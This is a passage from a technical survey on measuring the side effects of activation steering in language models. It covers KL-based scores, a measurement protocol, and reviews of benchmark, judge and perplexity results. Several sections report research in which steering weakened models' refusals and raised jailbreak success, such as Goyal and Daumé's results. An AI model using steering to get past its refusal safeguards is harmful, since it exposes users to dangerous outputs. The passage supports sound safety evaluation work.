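When only the logit of "cocoa" rises, the probabilities of "tea" and "coffee" keep the same ratio, so the distortion is zero and all 0.14 nats come from the intended shift. If the vector also adds 1 to the logit of "coffee", the forward score is 0.20 nats, with 0.09 from the intended shift and 0.11 from the distortion. The intended part is smaller than before because the probability of "cocoa" now reaches only 12%. Adding a further 0.4 to the logit of "cocoa" would bring its probability back to 17% and the total to 0.26 nats, with 0.11 still from the distortion.

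Only the distortion should count as collateral damage. The distortion is never negative, so any intervention that brings the target to probability q_t has a forward divergence at least as large as the intended part. A single-logit bonus reaches exactly this minimum. The intended part is therefore unavoidable for a given q_t, while the distortion depends on the vector and could in principle be zero.

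When the target token is rare, the forward score measures almost only collateral damage. In the previous section, side effects on other tokens raised the score for a bonus of 5 from 0.0014 to 0.13 nats, so about 99% of it is distortion. When the target is already common, most of the score may come from the intended change.

The split counts any rise in the target token's probability as intended, because the vector's purpose was to raise it regardless of context. One objection is that a promoted word does harm wherever it doesn't fit, even if the other tokens keep their ratios. A user who wants the word only in suitable places can measure the intended part separately on prompts where the word doesn't belong, and set a limit for it there. The split also depends on which tokens count as the target. If the target is "cocoa", a rise in "Cocoa", which is a different token, counts as distortion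 unless the researcher groups the two before calculating the split.

The chain rule also applies across positions, so the divergence for a whole text is the sum of the divergences at each position, averaged over the texts that the first model generates. Researchers can therefore calculate both parts at every position and add them up. The same split applies to KL(steered‖unsteered) on steered text, but not to the reverse score, which includes the change in entropy.

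### A protocol

The following procedure measures both scores and the split for one vector at one strength.

1. Choose held-out prompts, which played no part in building the vector or selecting the layer and strength. Include prompts where the target would fit and prompts unrelated to it, and report the two groups separately. A hundred prompts of each kind is a reasonable start, since published tests have used between 40 and about 200.

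2. Sample several continuations of each prompt from each model, at temperature 1 and from the full vocabulary. Use a fixed length, such as 200 tokens, and report the scores for early and late tokens separately, because repetition may take a while to develop. If some texts end early, count the end-of-text marker as a token and divide the summed NLL by the total number of tokens. Averaging each text's own average would give short texts extra weight.

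3. Steer the same positions when scoring as when generating. If the vector acts on the prompt and on every generated token during generation, it must do so when the steered model scores a text. The unsteered model must process the prompt again without the vector, because activations saved from a steered run would carry the steering into the baseline. Score only the continuation.

4. Score every text with both models. The four resulting averages give the forward score, the reverse score, KL(steered‖unsteered) and the change in entropy. At each position, also compute the divergence over the whole vocabulary and split it into the intended shift and the distortion. This is more precise than using only the probability of the token that happened to occur. Taimeskhanov and colleagues make a related point about measuring a concept by how often it turns up in samples: the probabilities can change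 while the concept's tokens remain too rare to appear.

5. Calculate differences within each prompt before averaging over prompts. For the forward score, both models score the same text, so most of the variation between easy and difficult texts cancels. The reverse score compares different texts and is much noisier. In the "cocoa" example, if tokens were independent, a standard error of 0.01 nats would require about 900 tokens for the forward score and about 27,000 from each model for the reverse score.

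6. Estimate the uncertainty by bootstrapping over prompts. Draw a new set of prompts of the same size, with replacement, recalculate the average, and repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval. Resampling individual tokens would make the interval too narrow, because tokens in the same text depend on one another.

7. Repeat the measurement with 20 or more random vectors of the same length, at the same layer and positions. As a check on the procedure, also run it with α = 0. The forward score should then be zero apart from rounding, and the reverse score between two independent sets of unsteered texts shows how much variation comes from sampling alone.

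The random vectors in step 7 test whether the damage comes from the direction of the push or only from its size, so they must be the same length as the steering vector. Murphy and Brostow point out that, after normalisation, a push only tilts the residual stream's direction. A shorter random vector tilts it less, which makes the steering vector look worse by comparison.

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) shows that steering in different directions can have very different effects on perplexity. On WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, random vectors left perplexity near its unsteered value of 4.81. Suppressing fabrication at a strength of 1.5 raised it to 13.85 with a vector taken from the last token of the prompt, and to 276 with one taken from the response. These figures aren't forward scores, because the text comes from an outside corpus, but the same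 comparison with random vectors applies to free generation.

### Experiments in which the steered model scores the text

Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, used the measure closest to the forward score. They steered Llama 3 8B, a chat model from Meta, towards personality traits, political bias and safety-related traits such as honesty and power-seeking. They considered ordinary web text a poor test because the model had been tuned to answer questions. So they had the unsteered model answer questions, then measured how much steering changed the NLL of each answer. They describe this in a footnote as an approximation to the KL divergence.

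One set of questions came from a published collection of yes/no questions about model behaviour. For the other, Hao and colleagues prompted DeepSeek R1 for questions that a model steered towards a given trait would answer differently. They report that at strength 1, perplexity worsened on almost all topics in the yes/no set and showed no detectable improvement on the generated questions. Strength 1 is within the range where the same vectors increased the intended behaviour on test questions resembling those used to build them, so the rise in perplexity isn't just due to excessive steering.

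Hao and colleagues conclude that steering vectors generally harm performance, but a positive score is weak evidence for this. If the unsteered model's answers were sampled at temperature 1, the expected score is positive for any vector that changes the model's predictions, including one that improves the answers. The size of the score would be more informative, particularly if compared with the scores of random vectors, which they did not test. They also don't specify the unsteered model's decoding method, which could affect some of the scores.

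DeepSeek R1 selected questions that steering ought to affect, so a large part of any rise may be the change that the researchers wanted rather than collateral damage. The plot for the yes/no questions also uses column centring, which usually means subtracting each column's average. This removes any harm common to a whole column and leaves only the differences between combinations. The plot for the generated questions has no centring, so it is better evidence of an overall rise.

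In a preliminary test on outside text, Hao and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B with a feature for French from a sparse autoencoder, a network that separates activations into many features. Among random texts from the Pile, a large collection of training text, the loss fell most on a French text and rose most on a Dutch one. An average over the whole collection could hide both changes, so it is worth checking individual texts even when the mean score is small.

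The same calculation can also measure whether steering succeeds. *But what is your honest answer?* (2025) describes steering towards honesty when a prompt provokes a dishonest response. The steering counts as successful if the steered model assigns a low NLL to existing responses to the original question and a high NLL to the provoked ones. A rise in NLL is therefore damage only if the model should still be likely to produce that text.

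### Experiments that score the steered text

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) used the unsteered model to score steered responses. They worked mainly with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and repeated the experiments on Qwen3.6-27B. Before each conversation, the model received a malicious system prompt with instructions to be dishonest or dismissive, and the researchers used steering to try to restore honesty or compassion. They tested honesty on 112 prompts and compassion on 40.

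They compared fixed steering, which adds the same vector at every steered position, with two selective methods, which change an activation only if its component along the steering direction is below a threshold. One sets that component to a target value, and the other moves it to the other side of the threshold, by a distance that depends on how far below it was.

The unsteered model then scored the first 50 tokens of each response, with an honest or compassionate system prompt in place of the malicious one. It also scored its own responses to the same prompt as a baseline. The cross-entropy was lowest near the best setting for both selective methods and for fixed steering towards compassion, but it rose at higher strengths for fixed steering towards honesty.

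The best setting may still have caused damage, despite the low point in cross-entropy. Without steering, the responses follow the malicious prompt, so they may already be unlikely under the honest or compassionate one. As steering counteracts the malicious prompt, the responses become more like the baseline and the cross-entropy can fall, even if the vector also damages them. Steering the model under the honest or compassionate prompt would measure the damage without this recovery effect.

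Coherence ratings support this reading. At the best setting for fixed steering towards compassion, a judge model rated coherence at 87 out of 100, compared with 94 for the baseline, although the cross-entropy was near its minimum. Because of the 50-token limit, any deterioration late in a long response would also not affect the score. At strengths of 4 and above, fixed steering towards compassion increased the average response length from about 360 tokens to about 1,000.

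Herbster and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.9, so their cross-entropy difference isn't exactly a divergence plus a change in entropy. Those settings remove many unlikely tokens before scoring, which may hide damage that would appear at temperature 1, but they are closer to how people use chat models. Sampling with both these settings and temperature 1 would show how much damage there is in typical use and how much these settings hide.

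*Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) also reports perplexity for steered and unsteered text. The experiment steered a model towards several values at once and compared plain addition of the vectors with a correction for their overlap. The correction makes the pushes larger, and the test used the set of vectors with the most overlap. Over 50 questions, mean perplexity was 2.27 without steering, 2.48 with plain addition and 2.60 with the correction, rises of roughly 0.09 and 0.14 nats per token. These are reverse scores only if the unsteered model did the scoring.

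Average fluency ratings were 4.16 without steering, 3.98 with plain addition and 4.00 with the correction. The corrected text had a higher perplexity than the text from plain addition but was rated no less fluent. Fifty questions are too few to establish such small differences without confidence intervals, and an entropy measurement would show whether perplexity rose because the text was stranger or only because it was more varied.

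In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) compared the perplexity of steered and unsteered text. They steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct towards a tense, such as the past, or an aspect, such as the progressive ("is driving"). They applied the vector to the last position at every generation step and used greedy decoding. The models wrote a random sentence, repeated a sentence, or changed its tense or aspect.

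For each combination of task, target and steering method, Klerings and colleagues selected the layer and strength that produced the most successful outputs after excluding degenerate ones. The relative change in perplexity was below 10 in 8 of 14 combinations for Llama and 11 of 14 for Qwen. The repetition task had outliers with every steering method, and output quality collapsed when Qwen wrote random sentences with a steered aspect.

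Klerings and colleagues describe the changes below 10 as minor, but they give no unit. If the figure is a percentage, the limit is 0.10 nats per token. If it is a ratio, a change of 10 makes perplexity 11 times as high, a rise of 2.4 nats per token. They also don't name the model that calculated the perplexity, so it isn't clear whether this is a reverse score. Selecting the best settings makes the results more favourable than they would be at a typical strength. In any case, neither identity applies under greedy decoding.

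Some researchers combine effect and perplexity in one score. *Steerable Chatbots* (2025) uses a formula from von Rütte and colleagues that divides the change in the intended behaviour by the ratio of steered to unsteered perplexity. Incoherent text with high perplexity lowers this score, but a fall in perplexity raises it, even if the fall comes from repetition. A reverse score of −0.28 nats, as in the "tea" example, gives a perplexity ratio of 0.76, which increases the combined score by about a third. Reporting effect and perplexity separately avoids this problem.

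### No test yet for vectors that promote a single token

No published study appears to calculate either score for vectors built to promote one chosen token. The experiments above steer towards traits, values or grammatical forms, whose effects extend over many words. Their scores can't be applied directly to single-token steering, because the intended part of the divergence depends on how common the target token is and how far its probability rises.

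Two studies covered earlier come close to this measurement. Murphy and Brostow steered 19 models towards individual words, but they scored a fixed list of candidate words rather than freely generated text. Billa measured the KL divergence of single-token steering on 50 unrelated prompts. This is the right kind of quantity, but it describes the model's predictions after a given prompt, not the text the model would go on to write. Running the protocol on Murphy and Brostow's 300 words would cover targets of very different frequencies and show how much of the forward score is distortion.

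## What does a likelihood score miss, and which other measures can check it?

A likelihood score measures how far steering has moved a model's predictions, but not whether the text has become worse. The score can rise a lot after a harmless change and barely move after a harmful one. Other measures can detect what it misses, although each misses some things too.

### Where an average NLL misleads

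A fluent answer can still be wrong. Suppose a 200-token solution to an arithmetic problem depends on one digit, and steering lowers the probability of the correct digit from 0.9 to 0.3, with the remaining probability on a single wrong digit. The model now gets the answer wrong 70% of the time instead of 10%. The forward divergence at that position is 0.79 nats, but if nothing else changes, the average over the solution is only 0.004 nats per token. A change in punctuation habits could easily raise the average by more.

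Conversely, a change of style can raise the NLL without making the text worse. In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) steered models with random vectors to leave a detectable signature in their text. When Ministral-3-8B answered questions from the internet forum Explain Like I'm Five, steering raised perplexity from 8.12 to 17.99, an increase in NLL of about 0.80 nats per token. Ardoin et al. inspected the answers and found no disruption of meaning, so they treat perplexity as a measure of how far the text has shifted, not of its quality.

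Their other results suggest that the shift did some harm. The average score that a trained quality classifier gave the same model's answers fell from 0.55 to 0.48. In a separate test, steering lowered Ministral's MMLU accuracy from 74.2% to 70.1%, while the three Llama models each lost less than one point. Perplexity may have exaggerated the damage, but it was highest for Ministral, which also lost the most accuracy.

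An average can also hide rare collapses. If 2% of texts collapse and each scores 3 nats per token worse, the average rises by 0.06 nats per token, the same as if every text had become worse by that amount. If the collapsed texts repeat themselves, the reverse score may improve, because repetition is easy to predict.

A small test may miss rare collapses. If 1% of texts collapse, a sample of 100 independent texts has a 37% chance of including none. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, a researcher needs about 300 independent texts with no collapses.

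Finally, a score reflects only how the model behaves on the test prompts. A vector that promotes "Sure" might have little effect on recipes or essays, yet make the model answer a dangerous request it would otherwise refuse.

### Perplexity on a fixed corpus and divergence on unrelated prompts

Measuring perplexity on a fixed corpus, such as FineWeb, tests every vector and strength on the same text, so small differences are easier to detect than in generated text. This reveals a general loss of predictive ability, but not errors that build up as the model generates its own text. Perplexity can also rise without any damage, for example when a model steered away from toxic language is tested on toxic text.

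The KL divergence on unrelated prompts also detects changes in the probabilities of tokens too rare to appear in a sample of text, and it can be measured without generating text if only the first token of the reply is compared. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *STEERINGSAFETY*, used this version to choose steering directions. They averaged the divergence at the last token of prompts from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and set a threshold of 0.1. They write that the check removes directions below 0.1, but its purpose requires removing those above.

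Without the check, unintended changes in other behaviours often more than doubled. But the check can miss side effects, because two replies can begin with the same word and then diverge, and everyday instructions don't show how a model responds to flattery or a dangerous request. Substantial side effects remained even with the check, as the results below show.

### Benchmark accuracy

A fall in benchmark accuracy can reveal fluent wrong answers that barely affect the average NLL. But on a four-option multiple-choice test, a model that only has to rank the options can score about 25% by chance, even if it can no longer write a sentence.

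A test that requires a written answer also detects a collapse in generation. In *Selective Steering*, Dang and Ngo (2026) extracted answers from generated text for five benchmarks. When they steered Gemma-2-2B by simple vector addition, its output became degenerate and its accuracy fell to 0% or 1% on every benchmark. With only 100 questions per benchmark, an accuracy of 60% has a standard error of nearly 5 points, so these tests can reveal a collapse but can't reliably measure a loss of two or three points.

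How much damage a benchmark detects depends on the vector. Herbster and colleagues found that MMLU was the most sensitive of their three capability tests. One of their selective methods for restoring honesty lowered Llama-3.3-70B's MMLU score by 16 points at the strength chosen for that method. The method also steered harmless inputs because many neutral tokens fell below the threshold meant to identify dishonesty.

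By contrast, *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that accuracy on MMLU and TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, typically changed by less than 5%, although it also reports changes of 8.5 and 12.3. Steering still made jailbreaks, prompts meant to get around a model's refusals, more successful, so stable accuracy doesn't rule out a harmful change in behaviour. The paper argues that because accuracy was stable, a general loss of ability didn't cause the jailbreaks.

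Combining several benchmarks into one number can also hide damage, because a gain on one benchmark can cancel a loss on another. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) used benchmarks for instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence to test a method that caps activations along one direction. It reports nearly 60% fewer harmful responses without a loss of performance, and slight improvements on some benchmarks at some settings. The researchers chose a setting by adding up the losses on all four benchmarks, so the separate scores are also needed to see whether performance fell on any of them.

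### A language model as judge

A judge model reads a response and grades it against a written rubric. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses separate scales from 0 to 2 for fluency and for relevance to the instruction. If a prompt asks about tea and the steered model writes a fluent story about a chocolate factory, the relevance score should fall even though the fluency score doesn't.

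They also combine fluency, relevance and expression of the target concept into a harmonic mean, which is zero if any of the three is zero, so a method can't make up for incoherent text by expressing the concept strongly. But the scales are coarse. Text with "at most minor issues" gets full marks for fluency, so one misplaced "cocoa" might not lower the score.

A judge may detect smaller differences by comparing two responses directly. Herbster and colleagues did this with AlpacaEval, using the unsteered model's responses as the reference. A win rate below 50% for the steered model means the judge prefers the unsteered responses overall.

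Judges' scores also depend on the choice of prompts. Yang and colleagues tested vectors on instructions in English, Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The vectors often still had their intended effect in the other languages, but relevance and fluency tended to fall more than in English. An English-only test could therefore underestimate the damage for a model with users in several languages.

A judge model's scores need checking before they can count as evidence. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, had one model grade responses for 67 behaviours on a scale from 1 to 4, and a model from another family regrade a subset. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.93. Random steering directions changed the scores by only about 0.007, so simply disturbing the model did not produce the effects they report. The two judges could still share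 a bias, such as a preference for long answers, which a small set of human ratings would help to find.

Classifiers built for another purpose can fail badly on degenerate text. When Dang and Ngo tested vector addition on Gemma-2-2B, one safety classifier labeled every response to harmful requests as harmful, while a second classifier and a judge model labeled none as harmful. The model's benchmark scores had also collapsed. Without a separate coherence check, the first classifier's result would look like perfectly successful steering.

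### Repetition, compression and foreign characters

Some kinds of collapse are easy to detect by counting. Dang and Ngo measure repetition using 4-grams, which are sequences of four consecutive items in a text:

repetition = (number of 4-grams − number of different 4-grams) / number of 4-grams

The word "cocoa" written 100 times contains 97 4-grams, all identical, so its repetition score is 0.99. On Gemma-2-2B, the average repetition score was 0.82 for an earlier method that rotates activations and 0.02 for Dang and Ngo's version.

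A score that counts repeated 4-grams can miss the damage typical of a vector that promotes one token. If "cocoa" is every tenth token but the words around it always differ, no 4-gram repeats and the score is zero. A test of single-token steering should therefore also count how often the target token appears.

The compression ratio is the size of the text after compression with the program gzip, divided by its original size. Repetitive text compresses well, so a low ratio suggests a loop, including one whose wording varies slightly each time. But random characters and very short replies compress poorly, so they get high ratios.

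On Llama-3.1-8B, Dang and Ngo's method had the highest compression ratio of the five methods, which is the best score, but also the highest 4-gram repetition, which is the worst. Differences in reply length could explain this disagreement, and comparing passages of equal length would avoid the problem.

Their third count, language consistency, is the share of characters that belong to the Latin script or are common symbols such as digits and punctuation. With the earlier rotation method, it fell to 0.76 on Qwen2.5-3B, so about a quarter of the characters came from other scripts. The count doesn't detect a switch from English to French, and it doesn't suit prompts that call for another script.

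Dang and Ngo also report perplexity, which is high for random gibberish that these counts would miss because it repeats little. The counts in turn catch loops, which can have low perplexity. None of the four measures would detect a false claim in fluent, varied text.

### A trained text-quality classifier

Ardoin and colleagues used a published classifier from NVIDIA that assigns probabilities to three labels: low, medium and high quality. They turned these into a score between 0 and 1:

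quality = 0.5 × p(medium) + p(high)

The classifier can compare large numbers of texts and detect poor writing that contains no loops. But it gives lower scores to text with Markdown formatting regardless of the content, and Ardoin and colleagues acknowledge that degraded text could still score highly. They argue that comparisons between steered and unsteered text remain valid because formatting and other confounders stay the same. This argument fails if steering changes the formatting, for example by making a model use more bullet points.

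The steering experiments used a repetition penalty, and if the unsteered baseline had none, the penalty could account for part of the difference between them. The quality score for Llama-3.1-8B's answers to the forum questions rose from 0.65 to 0.75 with random steering vectors. This gain more likely came from formatting or decoding than from better answers.

### When general ability looks intact

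In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé use "specificity" to mean the absence of unintended changes, and distinguish three kinds. General specificity means that steering preserves fluency and performance on unrelated tasks. Control specificity means that it preserves behaviour closely related to the target. Robust specificity means that it still preserves that related behaviour when prompts are unfamiliar or hostile.

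They tested all three while steering models to stop refusing harmless requests, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. The related behaviour was refusing harmful requests. They used 500 queries for each evaluation except the jailbreak test, which combined 25 jailbreak prompts with 100 harmful requests. Another model, Llama Guard 2, scored how harmful the responses were, and the safety score was one minus that score.

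The table gives changes in percentage points relative to the unsteered model. Each range covers five steering methods, all designed or adapted to preserve refusals of harmful requests.

| Model | MMLU accuracy | Safety on plain harmful requests | Safety with jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −8 to +3 | −10 to +1 | −30 to −19 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | −29 to −1 | −3 to +5 | −18 to −5 |
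| Llama-3.2-3B | −8 to +2 | −8 to +1 | −15 to −8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | −1 to 0 | +4 | −16 to −10 |

Qwen's MMLU score fell by 29 points with a vector optimised on example responses. No other combination of model and method had a statistically significant loss of general ability. Safety on plain harmful requests mostly did not decline, but safety under jailbreaks fell in all 20 combinations. For Llama-3.1-8B, the worst drop was from 55% to 25%.

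Goyal and Daumé found a possible explanation in Qwen's activations. When they plotted the activations along the two directions of greatest variation, harmful requests with a jailbreak prompt lay close to harmless requests. A vector that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests would then also affect harmful requests with a jailbreak prompt. This evidence is only suggestive, because a two-dimensional plot leaves out most of the activation space.

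The finding that general ability survived is also uncertain. The study based fluency on perplexity, and its scores appear to be perplexities with a minus sign. If so, one vector raised Qwen's perplexity from 3.78 to 4.64, an increase in loss of about 0.20 nats per token, but the difference was not statistically significant. The test may have been too noisy to detect real damage. The study also covers only one steering task and models of up to 8 billion parameters.

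The same three checks can apply to a vector that promotes "cocoa". A test of general specificity would use prompts on topics such as history or programming. A test of control specificity could use questions about tea and coffee, where the model should still name the right drink. A test of robust specificity could repeat those questions in another language or in the middle of a long conversation.

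### How steering one behaviour moves others

Siu and colleagues measured changes across a wider range of behaviours. They steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B with five methods to make them answer harmful requests, hallucinate less or show less bias. They then tested the behaviours they had not steered, using a collection of 17 datasets. Their summary measure, called entanglement, is

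entanglement = √(average of (steered score − unsteered score)²)

Squaring the changes gives large ones more weight. If one of 16 scores moves by 40 points and the rest stay the same, entanglement is 10 points, while the average change is 2.5. Improvements count as much as losses, so entanglement measures how much behaviour changes rather than how much worse it gets.

Steering had the largest side effects on social behaviours, such as flattering users or prolonging conversations, and on moral and political judgments, whichever behaviour it targeted. Averaged over methods, the most affected category changed by over 10% in Llama and about 5% in the other two models. Reasoning changed by less than 2% in every case, so a reasoning benchmark would have missed most of the side effects.

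The direction of the changes was hard to predict. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. Steering models to answer harmful requests increased flattery, but one method also made Llama and Qwen less likely to distort an opinion they were asked to rephrase. Reducing one kind of hallucination made Llama more biased and more willing to answer harmful requests, even when the researchers steered only on prompts that met a condition.

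Such changes can occur even when the text remains intact. Ong and colleagues steered Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B only at strengths that did not make the text degenerate. They used six sets of prompts, from coding tasks to borderline harmful requests, because a side effect can appear only on prompts that allow it. In 33% to 50% of the pairs of behaviours, steering one had a statistically significant effect on the other. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale, so many were small, but the largest exceeded one point.

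A single pattern, ranging from terse to elaborate answers, explained about 64% of the variation in these effects, so many side effects may be parts of one broad change in style. Safety still needs a separate test, because a vector's similarity to the direction associated with refusal did not correlate positively with its measured effect on refusal.

### How far reporting practice has come

A 2024 recommendation was that every steering study should report the loss of performance as well as the intended effect. Suggested methods included running small versions of popular benchmarks and measuring perplexity on high-quality text, such as a collection of human-written assistant conversations.

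Goyal and Daumé reviewed 12 steering methods and benchmarks, some of which are older than this advice. Eight included a check of either fluency or benchmark performance, but none included both. Two tested closely related behaviour, and none tested whether that behaviour persisted under hostile prompts.

Later studies have mostly followed the advice on benchmarks. Dang and Ngo used reduced versions of five benchmarks, *The Assistant Axis* used four, and Ardoin and colleagues ran all of MMLU. Studies have followed the advice on perplexity less often. Dang and Ngo, like Ardoin and colleagues, calculate perplexity on generated text instead. Yang and colleagues' suite has 15 metrics, including tests of jailbreaks, bias and truthfulness, but no likelihood measure.

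### A small set of measures

For a vector that promotes a single token, five measures cover most of one another's gaps:

1. The forward score and its distortion part, measured with the protocol in the previous section. They detect small changes in prediction that rarely show up in a sample of text.

2. The share of generated texts that collapse, based on 4-gram repetition, the compression ratio and the frequency of the target token. A text can count as collapsed if it is more extreme on any of these than 99% of unsteered texts of the same length, and the unsteered model's own rate then serves as the baseline. Reporting a share keeps rare failures from disappearing into an average.

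3. A comparison of steered and unsteered responses by a judge model that doesn't know which is which, with separate verdicts on coherence and relevance. The order of the two responses should be random. This check detects gibberish without repetition and fluent text that ignores the prompt, and it helps to distinguish a harmless change of style from damage.

4. Accuracy on a benchmark with written answers and at least several hundred questions. It detects fluent mistakes, which a judge may overlook if it doesn't know the correct answer.

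5. A test of closely related behaviour and of refusals, with and without jailbreak prompts. General benchmarks and ordinary instructions can miss these changes completely, as Goyal and Daumé's results show.

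## How much damage have experiments found?

Experiments have found anything from no detectable damage to complete collapse, and the same vector can cause either, depending on its strength. These experiments used vectors designed to bring out a behaviour, a style or a topic, not to raise the logit of one chosen token, so they give only indirect evidence about vectors that do.

Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Without Side Effects*, made an early attempt to measure the damage. They steered Llama-2-chat-7B towards refusing harmful requests by adding vectors at every token position in layers 2 to 22. GPT-4 then graded the model's answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions on topics such as mathematics, coding and role play. Vectors strong enough to make the model safer also made its answers worse. In a footnote, they estimate that the loss was sometimes about one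 point on MT-Bench, roughly the effect of halving pre-training compute.

The estimate is now mainly of historical interest, because it covers the worse cases for one older model, with vectors acting in 21 layers at once. Stickland and colleagues also showed that training can prevent most of this damage. They trained the model to make the same predictions on ordinary requests with steering as without it. Their best method cut successful jailbreaks by 44% compared with the original model, while the MT-Bench score fell by only 1.5%. This supports their explanation that steering does harm partly because it produces internal states that did not occur in training.

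### How damage grows with strength

Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, tracked the damage as steering strength increased, up to collapse. They steered 13 models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, while the models summarised chat messages, news articles and scientific papers. At middle to late layers, they added vectors computed as differences of mean activations for sentiment, toxicity, readability and topic.

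In a check on 250 samples, GPT-5 mini rated summaries written at different steering strengths on scales from 0 to 1. The vector was apparently the one for readability, since simplicity rises with positive strength and falls with negative strength. The last column gives the share of a summary's two-word sequences that are distinct, so a low value means repetition.

| Strength | Simplicity | Fluency | Faithfulness to the source | Different word pairs |
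|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| −1 | 0.17 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| 1.5 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.44 |

In the positive direction, simplicity peaked at a strength of 0.5, where the summaries were still fluent. Raising the strength to 1.5 made them no simpler and cut the fluency score by almost a third. At 5, the summaries were less simple than without steering. The negative direction had more room for a useful effect, because the unsteered summaries were already simple. A strength of −1 lowered simplicity from 0.80 to 0.17 and fluency by only 0.04, but at −2 the text broke down in this direction too.

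Braun and colleagues describe two stages of breakdown. The model first invents facts that suit the vector, then at higher strengths repeats words associated with the vector. Without steering, Llama-3.2-1B wrote in its summary of one news article that the airline Finnair had been criticized for claiming that it didn't fly through Ukrainian airspace. With a positive-sentiment vector at strength 1.5, it wrote instead that Finnair had been praised for reassuring its passengers. Repetition counts and perplexity tend to miss fluent errors like this.

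The ratings in the table show a different order, with fluency falling sooner than faithfulness. The readability vector may be an exception, since Braun and colleagues found that sentiment vectors led to more invented facts than readability vectors did. The toxicity vector did the most harm. It clearly lowered the quality of Llama-3.1-8B's summaries at strengths above 1, but made them noticeably toxic only at about 2 and above, where many had become loops of toxic words.

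A similar curve appears when the steered model scores existing text. In *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*, Soo, Chen and colleagues (2025) steered Gemma-2-2B at layer 12 and measured its perplexity on 100 documents from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. They compared four ways of building a vector and averaged the results over nine targets, including anger, weddings and London. They varied the steering scale from 0 to 300. Every vector had length one before scaling, so the scale equaled the length of the added vector.

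Three of the four methods kept perplexity close to its unsteered value up to a scale of about 40. The fourth, which adds the direction of a single sparse-autoencoder feature, did noticeable damage at lower scales. Beyond 40, perplexity rose for all four, and above 150 the output was incoherent.

Soo and colleagues suggest that the bend near 40 marks a universal threshold. The curve alone is weak evidence for this, because damage that grows with the square of the steering strength also looks flat at first and steep later, even with no threshold. All of the perplexity curves also come from one layer of one model. A push of length 40 would be relatively weaker in a model with longer activations, so 40 can't serve as a limit for other models or layers.

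They also tested vectors for anger, Christian evangelism and conspiracy theories on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Accuracy stayed close to the unsteered model's at scales below 50, fell sharply between 50 and 150, and then approached zero. A score far below chance suggests that the model had stopped giving valid answers.

At very low scales, three of the methods slightly improved accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder test with up to ten options per question. Soo and colleagues compare this to how small amounts of random noise can help a model during training. Chance is a simpler explanation, because they used only 140 questions, ten from each of the test's 14 categories, and an accuracy of 20% on that many questions has a standard error of more than 3 percentage points. They report the gain for MMLU-Pro but not for perplexity, so it isn't evidence that weak steering improves a model's predictions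 of ordinary text.

### Large losses on exam questions

The largest average losses come from Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire that chooses the vector and its strength automatically. Given a plain-language request such as "be funny", it generates examples with and without the behaviour, finds the sparse-autoencoder features that distinguish them, and sets a value for each feature.

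*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) tested Auto Steer on Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B with 14 such requests. The models wrote out their reasoning before answering each of 171 MMLU questions, three from each subject. GPT-4o mini rated the reasoning out of 5 for coherence and for how well it showed the requested behaviour.

| Model | Condition | Behaviour | Coherence | Accuracy |
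|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Unsteered | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% |
| | Prompt asks for the behaviour | 2.98 | 4.62 | 66.2% |
| | Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% |
| | Both | 3.86 | 2.52 | 52.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Unsteered | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5% |
| | Prompt asks for the behaviour | 3.11 | 4.94 | 86.9% |
| | Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |
| | Both | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79.0% |

In their abstract, Sprejer and colleagues compare steering with prompting. Accuracy was 66% with prompting and 46% with steering for the smaller model, and 87% and 73% for the larger one. The right baseline for damage is the unsteered model, and compared with that, steering lowered accuracy by 17.8 points for the smaller model and 12.1 for the larger one. These drops include replies that never gave an answer in the required format, which were counted as wrong and were usually incoherent.

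Sprejer and colleagues conclude that prompting strikes the best balance. Prompting did no visible harm, but on the larger model that is partly because it had little effect. It raised the behaviour score there by only 0.02 points, compared with 0.48 for Auto Steer. The results on the smaller model are more informative, because combining prompting with Auto Steer produced more of the requested behaviour than Auto Steer alone and lost less accuracy. The behaviour itself therefore can't explain all of the damage.

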